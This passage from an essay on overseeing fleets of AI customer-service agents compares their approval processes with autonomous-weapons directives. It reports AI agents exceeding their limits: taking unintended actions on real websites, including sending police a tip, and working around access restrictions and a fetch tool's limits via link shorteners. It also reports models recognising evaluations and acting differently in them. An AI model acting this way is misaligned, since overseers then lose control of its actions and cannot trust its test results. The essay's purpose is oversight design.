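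The safety lead in the study was an AI agent, so the results don't show that naming a human executive would make a fleet safer. The main reason to name a person is accountability, because an agent can't answer to a customer or a court. That person should sign the operating limits and be able to stop the fleet without asking the sales department. They also need to understand the fleet well enough to deserve the blame if it goes wrong. Otherwise they would be accountable by rank alone, the problem Richard Moyes saw with autonomous weapons.

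### Which actions still need a person

The case for individual approval is strongest for actions that the company cannot undo, because only a check beforehand helps. When a supervisor can reverse a mistake the next day, checking then may be almost as good as checking beforehand, and it avoids delaying the thousands of actions that were right. Anthropic similarly designed Claude Code's automated check to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems.

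For the shop, the division might look like this:

| Action | If it is wrong | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding $30 | The shop loses $30 or asks for it back | None within the limits |
| Refunding $2,000 | The shop may never recover the money | A person, beforehand |
| Refusing a refund | The shop can pay later, if the customer complains | None, but a person hears appeals |
| Closing an account | The shop can reopen it, but the customer loses access in the meantime | A person, beforehand |
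| Deleting a customer's records | The data may be gone for good | A person, after a 30-day delay |
| Reporting a customer to the police | An officer may act on it before the shop can correct it | A person, every time |

Some harmful actions look minor when an agent takes them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken, including submitting a sensitive form. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. But filling in a form is technically simple, and a rule based on how much money or data an action involves would not have flagged it. Once an agent sends a message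 to an outside organisation, other people may act on it, and the company can't make them forget it.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. The shop can ask one customer to return $30, but it can't realistically pursue 10,000 customers, so the number of mistakes matters as well as their size. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it. Customers who wrongly receive a refund have little reason to mention it. Those who are wrongly refused one often complain, but the people least able to argue with a machine may just give up, which makes the refusal final in practice even though the shop could easily reverse it.

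Companies can often make an action reversible instead of having someone approve it. A shop can mark records for deletion and erase them a month later, or hold an unusual payment overnight. This protects against mistakes that a tired supervisor would have approved, provided someone checks the action during the delay. The delay does little harm when speed doesn't matter.

Where approval is necessary, making it rare will probably not be enough, because the testers in Anthropic's study missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. People approving a large refund should see the courier's delivery record and the customer's history, since the agent's summary may contain the mistake they are supposed to catch. The reviewers of the school in Minab had the same weakness if they all relied on one outdated record. Requiring approvers to give a reason in their own words would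 also help, as would a screen that looks nothing like the one for routine requests. There is no direct evidence that these measures would help approvers catch many more mistakes, so the shop should keep an automated check as well.

### Where refunds and weapons differ

Many of the differences make a fleet easier to control than a weapon. The fleet's mistakes are usually smaller, and the shop can often repair them. If staff check enough of the fleet's 2,000 refunds an hour, the shop will also soon have a good estimate of the error rate, which is much harder to get for a weapon. Two rounds of approval by senior executives would be excessive for an agent that reschedules deliveries.

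Other differences make the directive's method less reliable. The department approves a weapon for particular targets in particular conditions, but the models behind most agents are general-purpose. A customer can ask a refund agent for legal advice, or send it a document in a language nobody tested. The company can approve a narrow use and restrict the agent's tools, but it can't list everything people will ask.

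Agents also look for other ways to finish a task when one is blocked. A drone that reaches the edge of its area may keep flying because of a fault, but it won't search for a different route to the target unless someone designed it to. Claude did something close to this in some of the cases Anthropic reported in October. It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Users often want an agent to find another route, for example when a program won't install. But a limit with a gap in it may be worse than it looks, because a capable agent may find the gap even if its user means no harm.

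Test results are also harder to trust for AI agents than for missiles, because many AI models can tell when they are being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

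Agents sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Agents may therefore do badly in a test because they have misunderstood what the testers want.

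A company doesn't know which way its own agents' test results are wrong, so it can't correct them by subtracting a few points from the score. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal the behaviour in the four cybersecurity incidents, and the company says that building evaluations that represent how a system will behave in use is an open research problem. This uncertainty makes it more important to release a fleet in stages and to set limits that would contain the damage if the tests were misleading.

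Companies also lack a military chain of command. To the extent that the directive works, it works because officers have to follow orders and any of three officials from different offices can reject a weapon. In a small company, the same person may build the fleet, approve it and earn a bonus from the savings. A manager who raises the refund limit to $500 on a busy Friday may be thanked for it, and has at most broken an internal rule.

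Customers, courts and regulators can hold a company to account from outside, a recourse most people in the path of a weapon can't expect. But they usually act after the harm, and a customer who never learns that an agent made the decision is unlikely to challenge it. A company can partly compensate by having the payment system enforce the limits and requiring two people from different departments to raise them. The manager on that busy Friday would then need the agreement of a colleague whose bonus doesn't depend on the queue.
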